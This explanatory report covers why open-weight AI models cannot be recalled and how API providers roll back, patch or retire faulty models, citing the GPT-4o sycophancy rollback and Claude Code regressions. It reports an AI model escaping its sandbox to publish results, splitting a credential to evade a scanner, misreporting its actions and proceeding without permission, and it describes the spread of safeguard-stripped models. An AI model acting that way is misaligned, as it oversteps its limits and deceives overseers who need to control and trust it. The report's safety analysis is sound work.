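# Correcting open-weight AI models after release: why published weights cannot be recalled, and what follows

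## What it means to correct an AI model after release

Correcting an AI model after release means changing its behaviour, or withdrawing it, once people outside the organisation that trained it have begun to use it. What a developer can do depends largely on where the model runs. If a company runs a language model only on its own machines, it can change the model for every user at once. Once it has published the model for download, it can release a better version but must then wait for people to switch.

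### Weights, copies and derivatives

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights over many examples, and they hold nearly everything the model has learned. Llama 3.1 405B, which the US company Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that just loading them takes eleven Nvidia H100 chips. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint. The set Meta published is one checkpoint, and a later version with even slightly different numbers is another.

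An API-served model runs on machines its provider controls. Users send it text over the internet, through an application programming interface (API) or a chat page, and never hold the weights. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude work this way. By contrast, anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Llama. Many people call such models open source, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer "open-weight" because most releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. Users need neither the data nor the pipeline to run or change a model.

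People can download Llama and run it themselves, or use it through a hosting company that runs it on its own servers and sells access. In early 2025, this access cost about $5 per million tokens (word fragments) of input. Customers depend on the hosting company for fixes, much as ChatGPT users depend on OpenAI.

A hospital might download Llama so that patient records never leave the building. It could then fine-tune the model by training it a little further on the hospital's own discharge letters, which takes far less data and computing power than training from scratch. Next, it could quantize the result, which means storing each weight at lower precision. Using one byte per weight instead of two reduces the model to about 405 gigabytes and the hardware needed to run it to eight chips, sometimes with a loss in quality. The hospital now runs a derivative, a model made from another model's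 weights. Merging two models also produces a derivative, as does pruning, which deletes some of a model's weights.

Meta has no connection to the hospital's machine and no record of how the hospital changed the model. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) said in its report on open weights that developers who publish weights can no longer control or see what their users do. If Llama confuses two drugs with similar names, the hospital's derivative may well do the same, and Meta cannot correct the hospital's copy.

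### The case for learning from release

OpenAI has made the best-known argument that releasing AI systems helps make them safe. Under its policy, which it calls iterative deployment, the developer releases systems step by step so that it can find failures early and correct them before stronger systems arrive.

OpenAI gave this reasoning before it used the phrase "iterative deployment". When OpenAI (2020) gave outside developers access to GPT-3 through an API, it explained why it had not published the weights. Since nobody could predict what people would do with the model, an API felt "inherently safer" than an open-source release "where access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications". When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it described the release as the latest step in its "iterative deployment of increasingly safe and useful AI systems", with safeguards that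 drew on lessons from GPT-3 and from Codex, a model for writing code.

The fullest statement of this view is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025. OpenAI says it used to expect artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any cognitive task a person can) to arrive in one jump. In that case, working with weaker systems would be little practice for handling general intelligence, and a developer would do best to treat those systems with outsized caution, as OpenAI did when it at first held back GPT-2 in 2019. The company now expects a long series of steadily more useful systems, and argues that a developer in this situation makes "the next system safe and beneficial" by learning from how people use the present one.

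Proponents of iterative deployment see it as a reason for optimism. They argue that nobody has to foresee every failure of a very powerful model if weaker models fail first, society can bear the harm from those failures, and people have time to adapt along the way.

Some evidence supports the claim that developers learn from how people use a model. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes two results that laboratory work had not predicted. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but then encountered spam for dubious medical products and people roleplaying racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of generated texts because it thought long fakes were the danger, but a pilot showed that such limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules.

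The most recent statement, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), repeats the claim and adds conditions. Because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, developers must combine testing with close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and "the ability to pause or roll back ...", which they have only for models they run.

OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, whose name comes first on the 2022 post, objected more sharply. Fortune (2025) reported that he accused the company of rewriting its safety history in the 2025 statement, and argued that the new text tilts OpenAI towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His complaint is about how much proof of harm a developer should wait for, which matters more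 when the developer cannot take the release back.

### Five steps of a correction

Fixing a model can involve several different tasks, and OpenAI's 2026 post describes a case in enough detail to tell them apart. The company had built a model that could work unsupervised for very long stretches and given a limited group of its staff access to it.

1. Detect the fault. OpenAI was monitoring the model's use and saw it do things that the existing tests had not caught. Told to post some results only to an internal Slack channel, the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the sealed-off environment meant to contain it) and posted them on the public code site GitHub. In another session it cut a login credential in two so that a security scanner would not recognise it.
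2. Diagnose the fault. The company found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long sessions. It also concluded that its controls judged one action at a time, while the harm could lie in a sequence of acceptable-looking actions.
3. Make a repair. OpenAI trained the model to hold on to its instructions, and it built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.
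4. Get the repair to the copies in use. When OpenAI restored access, users met the strengthened model, with the monitor in place.
5. Retire the faulty version. OpenAI had already done this by pausing access once the incidents came to light.

The importance of controlling the running model varies greatly between the steps of correction. Control helps with detection because whoever runs the model can watch what it does, but outsiders also find faults. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) credit external evaluation with exposing the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to roll back an update of GPT-4o in April 2025. Diagnosis depends more on having the weights than on running the service, so publishing them helps. Some research into why a model behaves as it does requires direct access to its parameters, as Tse and colleagues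 note, and an API alone does not provide that access.

In the third step, retraining and the monitor have different requirements. Anyone with the weights, the skill and enough computing power can retrain a model. The monitor sits outside the weights, like a content filter, a usage limit or a ban on an abusive customer, and works only while the operator of the machine keeps it switched on. Casper and colleagues call such external safeguards trivial to disable for a user who has the model. A repair inside the weights can also be tampered with. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal workings, for example to remove its safeguards, and researchers call the amount of effort this takes tamper resistance.

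Delivering a corrected model and retiring the old one both require control over the model. A provider that runs the model decides which checkpoint its servers load and can cut off particular users. In a submission to the NTIA, OpenAI (2024) describes working with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The company points out that if the weights of those models had been public, the hackers could have run them on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI.

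In the hospital case, Meta could learn of the confusion over drug names from a published test, find the cause, and train a better checkpoint, all without access to the hospital's systems. But Meta could not install the new checkpoint there. The hospital would have to hear about it, decide to use it, and replace its current derivative with it.

### Corrected where?

The statement that developers correct failures can therefore mean two things. An in-place correction changes the behaviour of copies already in use, as the GPT-4o rollback did. A next-version correction appears only in a later model and leaves existing copies unchanged.

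The 2022 post gives a clear example of the second kind. OpenAI admits that it first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research artifact, and so filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. It put more effort into removing such text for later models, which was a real improvement but did not change GPT-3's weights.

When a model is served through an API, it can be hard to tell from outside whether the provider has corrected it in place or replaced it with a corrected version. The provider trains a better version, moves its users over and switches the old one off, which has much the same effect as correcting the original. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot move every user to the new version or switch off the old one. Meta can apply everything it learned from Llama 3.1 to its successors, but the hospital's derivative will go on confusing the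 two drugs for as long as the hospital runs it.

OpenAI describes both kinds of correction in its statements. Learning from the current system to make the next one safe is next-version correction, and any developer who can find out what went wrong can do it, whether or not the weights are public. Pausing and rolling back are in-place corrections. In its 2024 submission, OpenAI uses both senses within a few paragraphs. It says that it has seen the benefits of iterative deployment "across both product releases and weight releases", and also that serving its main models itself let it reduce risks after launch, often in ways that public weights would have ruled out. The two statements are compatible because the first is about learning and adjustment over time, and the second is about changing copies that people are already using. In a footnote to its 2022 post, OpenAI similarly says that the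 post's lessons apply most to developers who deploy through an API, though some should help those considering an open release.

GPT-2 is an example of iterative deployment with open weights. In 2019 OpenAI published the model in increasing sizes, with 124 million parameters (another word for weights) in February, 355 million in May, and then 774 million, with research into misuse between the stages. It released the full model, of about 1.5 billion parameters, after observing no significant misuse. At each stage OpenAI could still decide whether to publish the remaining sizes, but it could not recall those it had already published.

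The distinction affects how reassuring the correction record is, meaning the known history of failures in deployed models and how developers responded. Open-weight developers could in principle also apply lessons from past failures to later models. But the record also includes rollbacks, bans and new filters, which these developers can no longer impose on copies that other people hold.

### A one-way door, with some give in it

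A release is irrecallable if the developer cannot afterward withdraw or alter all existing copies. Publishing weights for anyone to download is the standard case. Tse and colleagues call such releases "one-directional" because the owner of a closed model can open it later, but nobody can close a model once it is open. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also describes sharing weights as irreversible. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary between ways of releasing a model at the point where the weights become public.

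A developer who waits can still decide whether to publish a model's weights, but cannot recall them after publishing. The same applies to other published material. After OpenAI's long-running model posted its results on GitHub, the company quickly closed the posting, but other participants in the same public contest had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

Users can still correct a model that its developer cannot recall. A hospital, for example, can replace its model whenever it likes. Some releases are also easier to recall than others. A developer that gives the weights only to vetted researchers knows whom to ask for their copies back. A licence can restrict what downloaders do with the weights and whether they may pass them on, although the NTIA notes that such terms can be hard to enforce. Some published models attract few downloads. The code-hosting company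 GitHub told the agency that even for material posted publicly "the default state is obscurity", and a model that hardly anyone has copied is easier to withdraw than a famous one. Taking a model off the main download sites also makes it much harder to get, but does not affect copies people already have.

A model's size also affects how far its use can be controlled after release. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the chips needed to run Llama 3.1 405B cost at least $200,000 with each weight stored in one byte and $300,000 in the original form, before servers and electricity. The figure for DeepSeek v3, a large Chinese open-weight model, was $256,000. Few individuals will spend that much, so much of the use of very large models runs through commercial data centres, where a legal demand or the host's own decision can still have some effect. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of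 the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors.

This protection is weaker than the prices suggest. Users can rent chips by the hour instead of buying them, and quantization cuts the number they need. Developers also train small models to imitate large ones, such as a version of DeepSeek's reasoning model with 8 billion parameters that runs on a personal computer. And people who can't afford to run a large model today can still store it. The 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B fit on an ordinary hard drive, and a copy can stay there until chips get cheaper.

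## How a fix reaches users of an API-served model

A company that runs a model on its own machines can deliver a fix overnight, without waiting for users to install it. Each request passes through several pieces of software before an answer comes back, and the provider has to choose which of them to change. That choice largely determines how fast the fix arrives and which users get it.

### Where a provider can intervene

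The quickest fix is usually to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the provider puts before each conversation. This requires no training, and the new wording can apply within hours. However, the change reaches only the users of one product. For example, OpenAI writes the system prompt for ChatGPT, but a developer who builds an app on the same model through the API writes a different one.

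Changing the weights alters the model itself but takes longer. OpenAI took about a day to restore an earlier checkpoint in the GPT-4o case described below. Training a corrected checkpoint takes much longer, and the new checkpoint helps only the users whose requests go to it.

Many providers also run classifiers, separate models that screen what users send and what the main model answers. A provider can adjust a classifier without retraining the main model, and the change can affect even customers who have asked for a fixed version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a model ID stay the same for as long as the ID exists, but the safety classifiers, the request router and the sampling logic (the rules for picking each next word) can change. A classifier covers only the service it runs on. For example, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service by default applies a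 content filter that OpenAI's own API does not have (Abraham and Bucknall, *Silent Updates*, 2026). The same GPT-5 model can therefore behave differently depending on which company a customer buys it from.

With routing, the provider leaves the faulty model unchanged and sends requests to another one. Groq, a hosting company, automatically sends requests for old versions of Llama to a newer version. The switch takes effect at the next request. Customers may never notice, since none of the providers Abraham and Bucknall studied reveals in its API responses how it routed a request.

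An account ban works just as quickly, but it stops one customer and leaves the fault in place for everyone else. In July 2025, for example, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under a clause in its terms about competing products. Bans suit misuse better than faults in the model, and they work poorly if the provider does not know who its customers are. Casper and colleagues list customer identity checks and misuse monitoring among the things an API makes possible.

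Retiring a model reaches the most users but is normally the slowest way to deliver a fix. Once a provider shuts a model down, customers lose the faulty version whether or not they wanted a new one. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, though previews may get only about two weeks. It reserves the right to move faster for safety or legal compliance. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice.

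### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI used two of these interventions, one after the other, to address the same fault. It published a short explanation that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

On Thursday, April 24, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. It finished the next day. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such a reward makes a model more likely to give answers that score well, and users' ratings can favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Besides flattering users, the updated model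 validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated tests looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But none of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy. Some staff who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and launched, a decision it later called wrong. In its first explanation, OpenAI blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. It disclosed the testers' doubts only in its second.

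OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it credits with quickly reducing much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took around 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The rollback finished about five days after the rollout began.

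OpenAI could act quickly in large part because it had a better-behaved version to return to. It could stop using the new checkpoint instead of repairing it, though this also meant losing whatever the update had improved. As a longer-term fix, OpenAI promised to change its release process by testing for sycophancy before launches and holding back a model over faults such as deception, even if its other results looked good.

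OpenAI appears to have acted on that promise at least once. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company dropped a release planned for October 2026. The model was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking permission.

### Three faults at once in Claude Code

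In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, complained that its answers had got worse. Finding the cause was harder than for OpenAI, which had one recent update to suspect. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes, none of them to the model's weights.

- On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, because long pauses made the program look frozen. It reversed this on April 7, after users said they would rather have better answers and choose less reasoning for simple tasks.
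- On March 26 it shipped a change meant to speed up old sessions by deleting the model's earlier reasoning, once, from any session left idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the deletion happened again on every later turn. The model went on working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
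- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that limited text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It removed the line on April 20, after a broader set of tests turned up a 3% drop on one of them.

Anthropic could easily undo each change once it knew which one to undo, but finding that out took weeks. The company started looking into complaints in early March but could not at first distinguish them from ordinary feedback, and neither its tests nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments made the memory bug especially hard to see, and confirming the cause took over a week. Anthropic credits the users who sent specific examples that its engineers could reproduce. OpenAI also thanked the people who had spoken up about GPT-4o. Both companies relied on users to detect the fault, even though the models ran on their own servers.

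Developers who called the same Claude models directly through the API were unaffected and did not need the fixes, because the faults were in the product built around the models.

### Aliases and pinned snapshots

Whether a correction to the weights reaches a developer's application depends on the model name the application uses. Some names are aliases, which the provider points at whichever version it currently recommends. DeepSeek has offered the alias deepseek-chat since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases under that name over nineteen months. An application that uses deepseek-chat gets both the improvements and the new faults in each release without any change to its code.

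Other names refer to pinned snapshots, each of which is one fixed checkpoint. Developers use them so that an application keeps behaving as it did in testing. An application that was using gpt-4o-2024-11-20, for example, in April 2025 should have received neither the flattering update nor its rollback.

A model's name does not always show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or moves to newer ones. Anthropic's older aliases, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, pointed to the newest dated snapshot of a model. In 2025 the company typically updated its aliases within a week of a release, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. From version 4.6 on, a name without a date, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, refers to a fixed snapshot, though Anthropic says it is commonly mistaken for a moving alias.

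A customer who uses a pinned snapshot doesn't automatically get a better checkpoint, even though the model runs on the provider's machines. The provider can still put a new classifier in front of the old weights. Otherwise, the customer keeps the old behaviour until someone changes the model name in the customer's code or the provider shuts the snapshot down.

Retiring an old model can take a long time. GPT-4o left ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, although business customers could keep using it in their own custom chatbots until April 3. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that the name chatgpt-4o-latest would leave the API that same month, after roughly three months' notice. Two dated GPT-4o snapshots from 2024 are still running. OpenAI plans to shut them down on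 January 14, 2027, and gave three months' notice, half the minimum it states for generally available models.

### What happens when a model is retired

Shutting a model down also ends the versions that customers have fine-tuned on OpenAI's platform, which stop working along with the base model.

When a developer retires a model from its own API, other companies can keep serving it. Anthropic notes that Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's cloud set their own retirement schedules for Claude. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on April 20, 2026, while Bedrock listed it until September 10, 143 days later. Bedrock kept offering a Cohere model for about eleven months after Cohere retired it. OpenAI sometimes lets customers who pay for dedicated capacity keep using a model after its shutdown date.

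An application that still requests a retired model gets an error message, not the new model, until someone edits its code. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, measured how long developers take to make this change. Kim searched GitHub for commits (recorded changes to a program's code) in which developers moved away from retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models. The search found 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects between 2024 and 2026. Of these, 5,139 matched an officially announced retirement, and 3,933 concerned models that were already shut off. Two people independently read a sample of 300 matched commits and judged only 62% of them to be genuine migrations, so Kim reweighted the results to allow for the false matches.

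An estimated 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date (95% confidence interval 79 to 84%). Of these late migrations, 9% came within a week of shutdown, 27% within a month and 55% within three months.

The study is good evidence that most developers act after the deadline, but the share whose service actually broke is probably well below 82%. Kim's abstract describes the late migrations as coming after the application had started to fail, whereas the two readers classed only 40% of them as repairs to a live application. Another 45% looked like planned changes and mentioned no breakage, and 14% tidied up lists of models. Some of the applications may have had no users at the time, though some developers may have fixed a failure without mentioning it.

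Migrations tended to happen earlier when providers gave longer notice. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice before retiring models, and 89% of migrations were late, compared with 66% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. When OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, a toolkit for building chatbots, only 13% were late. In Kim's statistical model, a notice period about 2.7 times as long was associated with roughly three-quarters lower odds of a late migration.

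The evidence that notice was the cause is weaker than that figure suggests. Kim compared only 13 retirements, and the link between notice and lateness was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The Assistants API was also unusual because leaving it meant rewriting code instead of changing a model name, which may have encouraged people to plan. And when a model has a safety fault, long notice keeps it in service for longer.

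The edits were mostly small. Applications that only sent prompts to a model needed a median of six new lines, while fine-tuned ones needed nearly 700. In 94% of cases developers had written the model's name directly into the source code, so they could not switch by changing a setting. Some developers had not known that anything was wrong, because in about 8% of genuine migrations the application had hidden the failure. One application that identified dog breeds had been answering "Golden Retriever" every time. Only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned an evaluation or regression test, which suggests that many developers changed models without checking whether the new one worked as well for their application. Kim could see only public code, and only commits whose messages named the retired model, so abandoned projects that never migrated would not show up.

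### What outsiders can check

OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to be subtle, so it did not announce it in advance. It later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. Abraham and Bucknall call a change a "silent update" if it materially affects how a deployed system behaves and the provider does not publicly disclose it. Their Silent Updates Scorecard measures how well outsiders can follow such changes.

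The scorecard's 29 questions cover topics including version names, release notes, retirement rules and whether safety tests refer to a particular version. One person scored nine companies that serve their own models, using public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores. The average was 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. Meta scored lowest, with 8 points, and OpenAI highest, with 23.

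All nine companies offer dated or otherwise versioned names for their models. Only two publish a list of which snapshot each alias currently points to, and only two mark safety-relevant changes in their release notes. Seven also run a chatbot, and none of the seven discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses.

The scores are low because published safety results are hard to connect to the model a customer is using, not because the companies skip testing. Seven of the nine publish numerical results. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers call the model by names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report does not specify which of these OpenAI tested. Anthropic comes closest, since it names the exact snapshot it evaluated, but none of the nine gives outsiders a way to verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated.

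Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven hosting services on four questions. Six got three points, and Fireworks AI got two. Only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs each model, which matters because quantization can alter a model's answers. Replicate labels every deployment with a content hash, a fingerprint computed from the files, so a tester can later confirm that nothing has changed. These examples suggest that most providers could offer more proof of what they are running.

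A low score on the scorecard means that when a provider announces a fix, outsiders mostly have to trust the announcement or rerun the failed test themselves. The provider's terms may restrict rerunning it, since six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, either outright or through broader clauses about competing products. The scorecard measures disclosure, so a low score is not evidence that a company often changes its models in secret.

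### Where the provider's control runs out

A fix can cause a regression, where something that used to work gets worse. The word limit in Claude Code, which was meant to make a new model less wordy, did this even though it had passed several weeks of internal testing before release.

A fix can also address a symptom but not its cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless example. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI noticed the increase but did not find it especially alarming. Some months later, it traced the habit to a reward used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but two thirds of its uses of "goblin". The habit had also spread to answers given without that personality.

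OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it had the habit too. The company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to limit mentions of goblins, and published a command that lets users remove the instruction. The instruction doesn't change GPT-5.5's weights, so the habit can return wherever the instruction is missing.

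Users may not want the corrected version. When OpenAI set a date for retiring GPT-5.6 in November 2026, fans complained that its replacement, GPT-6.2, was inferior, according to *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026). A provider can retire the old version anyway, but it has a commercial reason to hesitate, especially when users enjoy the fault. The users who tried the flattering GPT-4o before its launch liked it. Anthropic says the downsides of retirement include forcing users to move to a new version and cutting off researchers' access to old models. It has committed to preserving the weights of retired models and hopes eventually to make past models available again.

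None of these interventions would affect a stolen copy of the weights running elsewhere. A rollback also cannot undo harm that has already happened. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as endorsing harmful content, was in use for several days. A more balanced answer the following week would not have helped anyone who had already quit a job or stopped a treatment on its encouragement.

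## Where published weights go and why they cannot be called back

A developer cannot recall every copy of a model's weights after publishing them, but it might still hope to remove most copies, or at least the ones that are easy to find. Its chances depend on who holds them.

### The path of a checkpoint

Most open-weight releases begin with an upload to Hugging Face, a company whose website is the main place for sharing models. The files go into a repository, a page that belongs to one account. Either the account's owner or Hugging Face can delete the repository at any time. Some developers gate the page, requiring people to accept conditions or share their contact details before downloading. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) attributes a little over 3.6% of downloads to gated models, including Meta's Llama series. Gating can give the developer a record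 of who downloaded the files, but the developer still can't delete those people's copies.

Downloading a model puts a complete copy on the user's machine, and from then on only whoever controls that machine can delete it. Nobody knows how many copies of a given model exist. Download counts are a rough guide at best, partly because software downloads models automatically. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads a small, outdated model during routine testing.

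Some people re-upload the files under their own accounts, creating mirrors. The account owner or the host can delete a mirror, but the original developer can only ask them to.

Other accounts convert the weights into quantized files that run on ordinary computers. Longpre and colleagues describe a layer of intermediaries between the developers who train models and the people who use them. Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) received over 22% of recent downloads. People who download from these groups may never visit the original developer's page, and the converted files remain available if that page disappears.

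Fine-tunes and merges contain the original weights in altered form. Most are complete models, so they keep working if the original is removed. An adapter, however, is a small file that stores only the changes and needs the base model to run. If the base model is removed, newcomers cannot use its adapters unless they find the base model elsewhere.

Programs for running models at home often have their own libraries. With Ollama, one of the most popular, a single command downloads a compressed model from Ollama's registry and starts it. Only Ollama, not Hugging Face, can delete models from that registry, and the files that users have already downloaded stay on their computers. Hosting companies also hold copies, and each decides when to stop serving them.

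### How far the copies branch

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the public descriptions of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Uploaders can record which model theirs comes from, and the researchers used these records to draw family trees.

One tree starts from IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 146 derivatives. Granite has eighteen direct children: five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized versions. The remaining 128 models, spread over several further generations, all descend from two of the fine-tunes. If IBM persuaded the owners of all eighteen direct children to delete them, the other 128 would still be there.

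Most families are wide and shallow. The researchers counted 191,072 links between a model and its fine-tune, but only 40,922 chains in which someone had fine-tuned a fine-tune. A few lineages run to nearly 40 generations. Merges are much rarer than other derivatives, but each joins two or more families and could inherit a fault from any parent.

Information about a model tends to get lost when others build new models from it. In about 15% of some 320,000 parent-child pairs, the child had a different licence from its parent. The most common change was from a restrictive licence to a permissive one, sometimes against the parent's terms. A parent's description was also about twice as long as its child's, on average. A developer who adds a warning or restriction to the original page therefore can't count on it reaching people who use a derivative.

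These trees leave out a great deal. They contain only models on Hugging Face, and only relationships that an uploader recorded.

Longpre and colleagues measured downloads instead of pages, using Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. The logs covered 2.2 billion downloads, counting at most one download of a model per user per day. For 2,875 of the most popular models, which account for about half of all downloads, paid annotators also identified what each model was derived from. Fine-tuned models received 21% of the downloads in this group, models given a further round of general training received 16%, and quantized models received 4%. About 7% of downloads went to models at least two steps away from the original.

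A developer's own page is thus only one of several places where people get its model. The 4% for quantized models probably understates their current importance, because it averages over five years in which quantization spread quickly. In the same study, models that use quantization rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025.

Most models never spread this far. Longpre and colleagues excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on the site but only 2.4% of downloads. Developers have the best chance of withdrawing a model when few people have downloaded it.

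### Models with their safeguards removed

Developers have particular reason to want to recall derivatives that have been stripped of their safeguards. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) maps how such models spread between January 2024 and early March 2026.

The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 telltale terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. This produced 17,727 candidate repositories. GPT-5 then sorted these and rejected about 30% as false hits. The remaining 12,360 included 3,471 original uncensored models, whose uploaders had removed the safeguards, and 8,164 repackaged copies, which were existing uncensored models compressed to run on consumer hardware. The rest were merges and datasets.

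That is an average of 2.4 repackaged copies per original, but the number varies widely. Other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, or 9.4 per original. Without that producer, the average falls to about 1.9, and some originals may have no copies.

The people who remove safeguards from models are mostly different from those who redistribute the results. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers and at least 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the producers also redistributed. Most producers (61%) had published a single uncensored model. The largest redistributor, which takes requests from the public, made 36% of all the repackaged copies. The top three together made 52%, and one of the smaller two describes itself as part of the largest one's team.

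Because of this concentration, a host could remove about half of the repackaged copies in the study by closing three accounts. The other thousand or so redistributors could still convert the same models, since they work from public pages and need no one's cooperation.

Triangle104, the second-largest redistributor, had published 936 of the copies. Some time after 10a Labs collected its data, the account and all its models disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs gives no reason for the removal. It says copies of these models persist elsewhere, which is plausible because many accounts draw on the same originals. But it doesn't report how many of the 936 had another public copy, so some may now be hard to find.

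Even if an uncensored model disappears completely, a similar one may replace it, because anyone with the base model can make one. This became much easier in November 2025, when new software automated most of the work. Producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month before then and about 338 a month afterwards.

The counts are approximate because nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand and the figures are for repositories, several of which can hold the same weights. The study also leaves out private copies, self-hosted files and ModelScope, a Chinese site similar to Hugging Face, so the real number of copies is probably higher.

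### Withdrawing Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway, a New York company, created the 2022 image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 with funding from another AI company, Stability AI. The two companies sometimes disagreed about who could publish it. Hugging Face's *Report: Legal issue(s)* thread records a request to take down Runway's upload. Hugging Face marked the repository as disputed and invited both companies to comment, but the model stayed up.

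A more serious reason to withdraw Runway's model came in December 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory found that LAION-5B, a huge index of online images, contained links to child sexual abuse material. The model had been trained on LAION data and, according to the Stanford researchers, was the most popular one for generating explicit imagery. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, wanted legitimate platforms to stop offering such versions for download. Fortune (2023) described the aim as making the old model disappear from "all but the darkest corners of the internet".

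LAION took its dataset offline immediately. The model stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months, until Runway deleted it in late August 2024, as ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported. Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained. It may have had another reason, since David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company only days earlier why the model was still public. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) treats the removal as an apparent response to its writers' questions. Hugging Face told the writers that it had not taken the model down.

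In the previous month, people had downloaded the model from Hugging Face over 6 million times, more than any other image generator on the site. It remained on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, along with hundreds of derivatives. Civitai told IEEE Spectrum that it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

The model soon returned to Hugging Face too. By September 7, a community account called stable-diffusion-v1-5 was hosting a mirror there, and another account posted what it called an archival re-upload, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*. Longpre and colleagues ranked the models created between August 2024 and August 2025 by their downloads over that year, and both copies counted as new because the ranking used upload dates. The mirror came second with 2.4% of downloads, just behind the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and the archival copy came fifth with 1.1%. A year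 after Runway removed the model from the site, it was nearly three years old and still among the most downloaded there.

People have since made more copies from those copies. Another upload, *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, carries a notice that it mirrors the deprecated Runway repository and is not connected to Runway.

### Withdrawing WizardLM-2

Runway acted nearly two years after the model came out, when millions of people had had time to save it. Microsoft once tried to withdraw a model within hours.

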